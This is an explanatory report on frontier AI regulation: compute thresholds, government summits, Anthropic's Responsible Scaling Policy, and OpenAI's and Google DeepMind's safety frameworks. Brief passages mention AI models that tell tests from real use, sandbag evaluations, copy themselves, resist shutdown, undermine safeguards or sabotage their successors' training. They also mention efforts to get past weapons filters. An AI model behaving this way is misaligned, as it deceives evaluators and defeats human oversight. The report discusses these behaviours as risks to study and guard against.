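# How governments regulate frontier AI and how the companies that build it manage its risks

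## Frontier models, compute thresholds and safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions, summarize a contract and operate other computer programs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. A model that led the field in 2023 is unremarkable now, and each law sets its own criteria for which models it covers.

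In 2023, the companies that train frontier models (developers) began to publish rules for how they test and release them. Governments have since added laws, voluntary agreements and reviews. Most of the rules concern a few severe dangers: a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or act outside its developer's control.

### Who can build a frontier model, and who knows what it can do

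Training starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The developer then trains the model further to fit it to particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

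Staying at the frontier costs much more than one training run. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power ("compute") in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. SpaceXAI, the smallest user of the five developers studied, had about 615,000. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and there are few large owners to rent from. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025.

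Developers can get close to the frontier more cheaply through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that because distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, it spreads existing abilities to more companies but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

Outsiders mostly rely on developers to tell them what data went into a model, how much compute its training took, and how it behaved before anyone added safeguards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of developers' openness, found companies most opaque about training data, training compute, and what happens to their models after release. Average scores fell by 17 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, as *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes. Some of the secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but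 it still leaves regulators dependent on the companies they regulate for information.

The gap is widest for models that a developer uses internally but has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a law may apply only to models above a training compute threshold, but the regulator often has no authority to demand the compute figure until it has established that the law applies.

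### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains publicly how it tests models for severe risks, what safeguards it applies and who decides on release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The frameworks differ in wording and strictness, but most follow the same four steps. The example of Calder, an invented developer, shows how these steps apply to a biological risk.

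Calder first identifies the risk by setting out a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI model to serious harm. In Calder's threat model, a person with an undergraduate science education and no expert help uses the AI model to overcome the practical difficulties that normally stop amateurs, and produces a known biological weapon.

Next, Calder sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It chooses "substantial help to a novice, beyond what the internet already offers." Real frameworks use similar wording. OpenAI's, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline matters because the same model looks more dangerous against a weak baseline than against a strong one. To make its threshold measurable, Calder decides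 that a model reaches it if novices with the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in laboratory procedure as novices with only a search engine.

The third step is a capability evaluation. Calder splits 60 volunteers into two groups, one using a search engine and the other using the model. The search-engine group completes 20% of the steps and the model group completes 46%, or 2.3 times as many, so the model has crossed the threshold. For the test to be valid, the model must be able to show its full ability, so Calder switches off its refusals and gives it good tools and plenty of time. Evaluators call this elicitation. Even then, a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues report.

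Finally, Calder must apply safeguards or withhold the model. It might filter dangerous biology requests, monitor accounts for misuse, limit the full model to vetted researchers and protect the weights against theft. If its own testers still get past these measures, the framework requires Calder to withhold the model and perhaps to stop developing it. In 2025 several real developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues write.

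Published frameworks differ in which steps they include. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, all described safeguards for release, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to eliciting a model's full abilities, even though a weak test can make a highly capable model look safe. In every case, the developer sets any thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the results.

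### Counting compute

The requirements in a safety framework depend on what a model can do, which nobody knows until the model has been trained and tested. Lawmakers wanted a criterion they could check earlier to decide which models a law covers. Most chose a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

Compute is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers also write "FLOPS" for operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the source of the usual US threshold, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

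For a common type of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut their training text. The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

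6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is almost ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, above which the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk." It is 4% below the usual US threshold of 10^26.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. With 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak, the same training run would take about 28 days. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. An error of that size doesn't matter for a model far above the EU threshold, but it could easily put the estimate for a model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations above the American threshold.

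### What compute misses

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, lists three advantages of compute as a legal test: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training begins, and data center operators may be able to verify it. The report still advises against using compute alone, because compute predicts danger poorly.

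One reason is that training keeps getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in three years, and a model with that ability would fall below both the EU and American thresholds. At the fastest rate, this would happen within a year.

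Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold imposes duties based on the compute used while a model is running. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which might match one trained with 10^26 if it made many attempts at each problem or reasoned for longer. Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger "parent" model, creates another gap. The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the compute that went into the parent, so a capable copy can have a small official total. Fine-tuning, meaning extra training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and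 likely to fail to mitigate risk."

Compute thresholds can also depend on the type of training data. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models, because even a small model of this type could be dangerous.

Outsiders also cannot see how much compute a developer used to train a model. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Where developers had published too little, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its table put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the 10^26 line used in the US. A year later, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), listed GPT-4.5 among three models that Epoch placed above 10^26.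 A regulator working from public estimates could not have been sure whether a US threshold covered the model.

Compute still works tolerably as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, provided that someone keeps the threshold up to date and can add dangerous models that fall below it. The filter will catch more models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

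### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Government rules for frontier models date largely from the autumn of 2023. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require developers above the compute threshold to report their training plans, their measures to protect model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The order did not require developers to obtain a license before releasing a model.

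Days later the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI and started the process that led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Four large developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024.

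At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a more specific set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in Paris, to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep it below those thresholds.

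Four more companies joined later. But the commitments are voluntary, carry no penalty, and leave each company to define which risks are intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate." The UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 countries would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. In March 2025, a month after that summit, METR still found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

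President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Paris meeting dropped "safety" from its name and became the AI Action Summit, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026. CSIS describes these summits as turning toward investment, adoption and national sovereignty. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 10^26 threshold survived the order's revocation because state legislators copied it into their own bills. Concern about risk returned to Washington in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

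### Disclosure, audit, testing and the power to stop a release

Governments have four main tools for overseeing developers, and the word "oversight" often blurs them together. Calder's biological test shows how much they differ.

Under a disclosure rule, Calder must publish its framework and perhaps its results. Biologists can then object that tolerating anything short of a twofold improvement among novices is too lenient, but they still have only Calder's account of the trial.

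In an audit, an outside body checks Calder's conduct against its framework or the law. An auditor with access to the records might find that Calder promised 60 volunteers and used 12. The auditor could also give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a bad framework. Developers have resisted several kinds of mandatory outside checks. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York put third-party requirements into their bills and then removed them, while Illinois kept one. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, says companies should not "grade their own homework."

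Testing examines the model directly. Government scientists could repeat Calder's trial with better elicitation, or test for a threat that Calder never considered. They need skilled staff, early access to the model and enough time before release, and a developer that cooperates only voluntarily can limit both the access and the time.

If the government's testers conclude that the model is dangerous and Calder disagrees, the outcome depends on whether any authority can delay, restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission can order a model's recall from the EU market. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners. Nothing in that section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, so under that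 order federal testers can warn Calder but cannot require it to delay the release.

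## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has issued eight more. From the start, the policy included a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. That November, it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

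### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

The original policy matched capability thresholds with increasingly strict sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about such models, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its post announcing a later rewrite. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI.

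After a year, Anthropic (2026) admitted to a few breaches of its own rules. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company judged the added risk minimal and loosened the rules, for example by allowing six months between full assessments instead of three.

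Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Filters called classifiers scan requests and answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions, outsiders earn rewards for finding ways around the filters, and tighter security protects the model weights. That same month Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by all sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

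| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | AI Safety Levels; promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Thresholds separate from safeguards; first threshold for AI that advances AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs; research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Weaker insider protection under ASL-3 |
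| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; unilateral promise to pause removed |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Research threshold requires progress itself to be speeding up |

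### Plans for Anthropic, recommendations for everyone

Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that structure and sets four thresholds. The first covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems trusted widely enough that they could sabotage important work, such as the training and testing of their successors. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

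The measures Anthropic plans for itself can differ greatly from those it recommends for the industry. Once a model can replace a leading weapons expert, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably defeat the filters or steal the weights. That would probably require security near SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

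Anthropic describes its plans in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals against which it grades itself. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic can change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. It has met some goals early. One was to develop an internal method that could match all the participants in its bug bounty program combined at finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule.

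### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report must explain what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway.

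Anthropic must have a report reviewed externally when both the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold, and the public version omits too much for an outside expert to judge the conclusions. Reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive an almost complete text and have 30 days to comment publicly. They can criticize both the report and its redactions.

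Anthropic also arranges reviews that the policy does not require. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the first Risk Report in May and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model, and METR thought the survey showed little about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

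The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. But the policy gives it no general veto over releases. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's stock market filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together.

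### What Anthropic promises if rivals do not slow down

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay a model. If it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic also promises to copy any clearly better and affordable safeguard that a rival adopts, though this does not necessarily involve a delay.

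In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise about what it will do if a rival with weak safeguards is close behind. Some developers have a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if others release comparable models without such safeguards. Anthropic has a similar freedom because it promises to delay only under favorable conditions. Those conditions may not occur often. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

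### The argument over dropping the pause

Anthropic's argument starts from a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do frontier safety research. The world may then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. According to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

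Anthropic adds that the old thresholds had not worked as clear signals. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they end. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Anthropic might also have been unable to reach the higher levels alone, since RAND describes its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible."

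Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects some people to be upset about the loss of hard commitments. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is true, but it also shows how little those commitments guaranteed. TechTrenches accepts Kaplan's logic and finds its soundness the most worrying part, because a sincere company with good reasons still gave up its strongest commitment once keeping it became a disadvantage.

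Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes the strategy behind the change. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market pressure spread them. Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies take an interest in it. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also pushes others to go faster, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate." A company could also set an example from second place. If that is right, Anthropic could slow down without losing the influence it says it needs.

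The most public criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, argues that a company cannot convincingly claim to be safe while weakening earlier commitments, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026).

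"Weakened" fits the pause, but "quietly" does not. Anthropic announced the rewrite, published its reasons and keeps the old versions online.

On November 30, Amodei restated the company's position that halting AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also proposed a law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The law would be similar to the rule Anthropic had dropped for itself in February, but it would bind every developer.

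### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, six weeks after rewriting the policy, Anthropic withheld Mythos, its vulnerability-finding model, from general release and limited access to vetted organizations. It later extended the access program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

None of the policy's four thresholds specifically concerns cyberattacks, so no specific rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos from general release. Version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, had just made explicit that the company could pause or take other precautions even where the policy did not require them. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, outsiders could not have pointed to a broken rule.

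### How fast is AI research accelerating?

The research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. To meet the second condition, Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI.

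Version 3.4 explains doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. To double the rate of progress, a developer would have to achieve roughly two normal years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81×, in one year. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further. Under a condition Anthropic added in July, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it is much faster than it would be without AI.

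METR investigated the question inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

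METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

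METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between that figure and a doubling of progress shows why the policy measures the models' improvement instead of researchers' productivity.

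The public cannot check much of this. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published benchmark figures are compatible with a doubling, but they range too widely to establish one on their own.

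Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

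METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The public report's conclusion may therefore have been correct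 but given readers a false impression of how close the call was.

### The threshold met in November

Anthropic's stock market filings show that its position changed within about two weeks. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three drafts. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

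A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows a determination based on expected progress. Using expected progress makes sense for an early warning, since benchmarks show faster research only after it has produced a better model, but it also makes the determination hard to check. As Zinner observes, Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

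Meeting the threshold triggers a set of planned measures but does not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's alignment, or whether Claude acts as its developer intends. Some of this work started earlier. The security projects had begun by April, and the filter-testing goal was complete in October.

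The effect on outside review is less certain. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and it must go to an external reviewer if it is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model. Anthropic has announced that it met the threshold but has not identified a current model that crosses it. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications." It was also considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

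In a November 30 essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* points out that the same essay recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. Amodei described the delay as proactive and not prompted by any safety incident. The policy's plans for the research threshold include neither a waiting period nor a training delay.

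### The separate compliance framework

California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic addresses these requirements in other public documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP may also satisfy some legal duties, but Anthropic limits it to the measures it considers most central.

Anthropic can change the RSP more freely than its compliance framework. Its board can amend the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The compliance framework must meet legal requirements, so removing a promise from the RSP does not remove a legal duty.

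The two documents also define catastrophic risk differently. In the RSP, the term generally means the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. California's law covers, roughly, risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could meet the legal definition without approaching the scale of harm the RSP describes.

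## The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from the document it wrote for regulators. The framework's second version dates from April 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. But in November, OpenAI still rated its newest model on the same scale. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026.

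### How OpenAI decides which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger must meet five criteria to become a "Tracked Category." OpenAI must be able to trace a plausible path from a model's ability to the harm, and to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be new in that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. It must also either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

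Three dangers meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through rules on political use and investigations of misuse. The criteria exclude any harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed, however large it becomes.

OpenAI also has five "Research Categories," which it studies without setting thresholds. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four cover models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or deliberately underperform on tests (called sandbagging).

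Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. The table's last column gives OpenAI's ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Category | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | High |
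| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, measured by superhuman research ability or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | High |

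OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development. In 2025 it had not yet worked out safeguards for the Critical level, so its framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ widely in the self-improvement row. OpenAI's speed test for Critical requires a fivefold increase over 2024, while Anthropic's research threshold requires a doubling. A company whose pace of progress had tripled could therefore be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

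### From test scores to a release decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which score on each would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such test, which has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The cut-off is 31%, about what a virologist in the top fifth of the profession would score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%.

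OpenAI calculates a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions would otherwise look less capable than it is. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. On the adjusted scores, Astra passed three of the four biology tests for a High rating, and OpenAI gave it that rating as a precaution.

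The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive," such as a laboratory trial or tests by outside experts. The group considers the cut-offs but does not have to follow them.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

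OpenAI commits to independent testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and if such testing is "available and feasible." It publishes its test results and reasoning for major releases but may redact them. Employees can request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

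The two documents differ in the risks they cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its own policy a year earlier. The framework includes manipulation because EU law treats large-scale manipulation as a systemic risk.

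### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around Critical Capability Levels. To set one, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. The framework applies this method to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which use a lighter version of the same process at a lower level of danger. So far these exist for weapons of mass destruction and for the risks from AI research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

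Google DeepMind tests for these abilities with early-warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level because a model might otherwise reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff, with outside experts as needed, estimate how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company raise a threshold after its own model has reached it.

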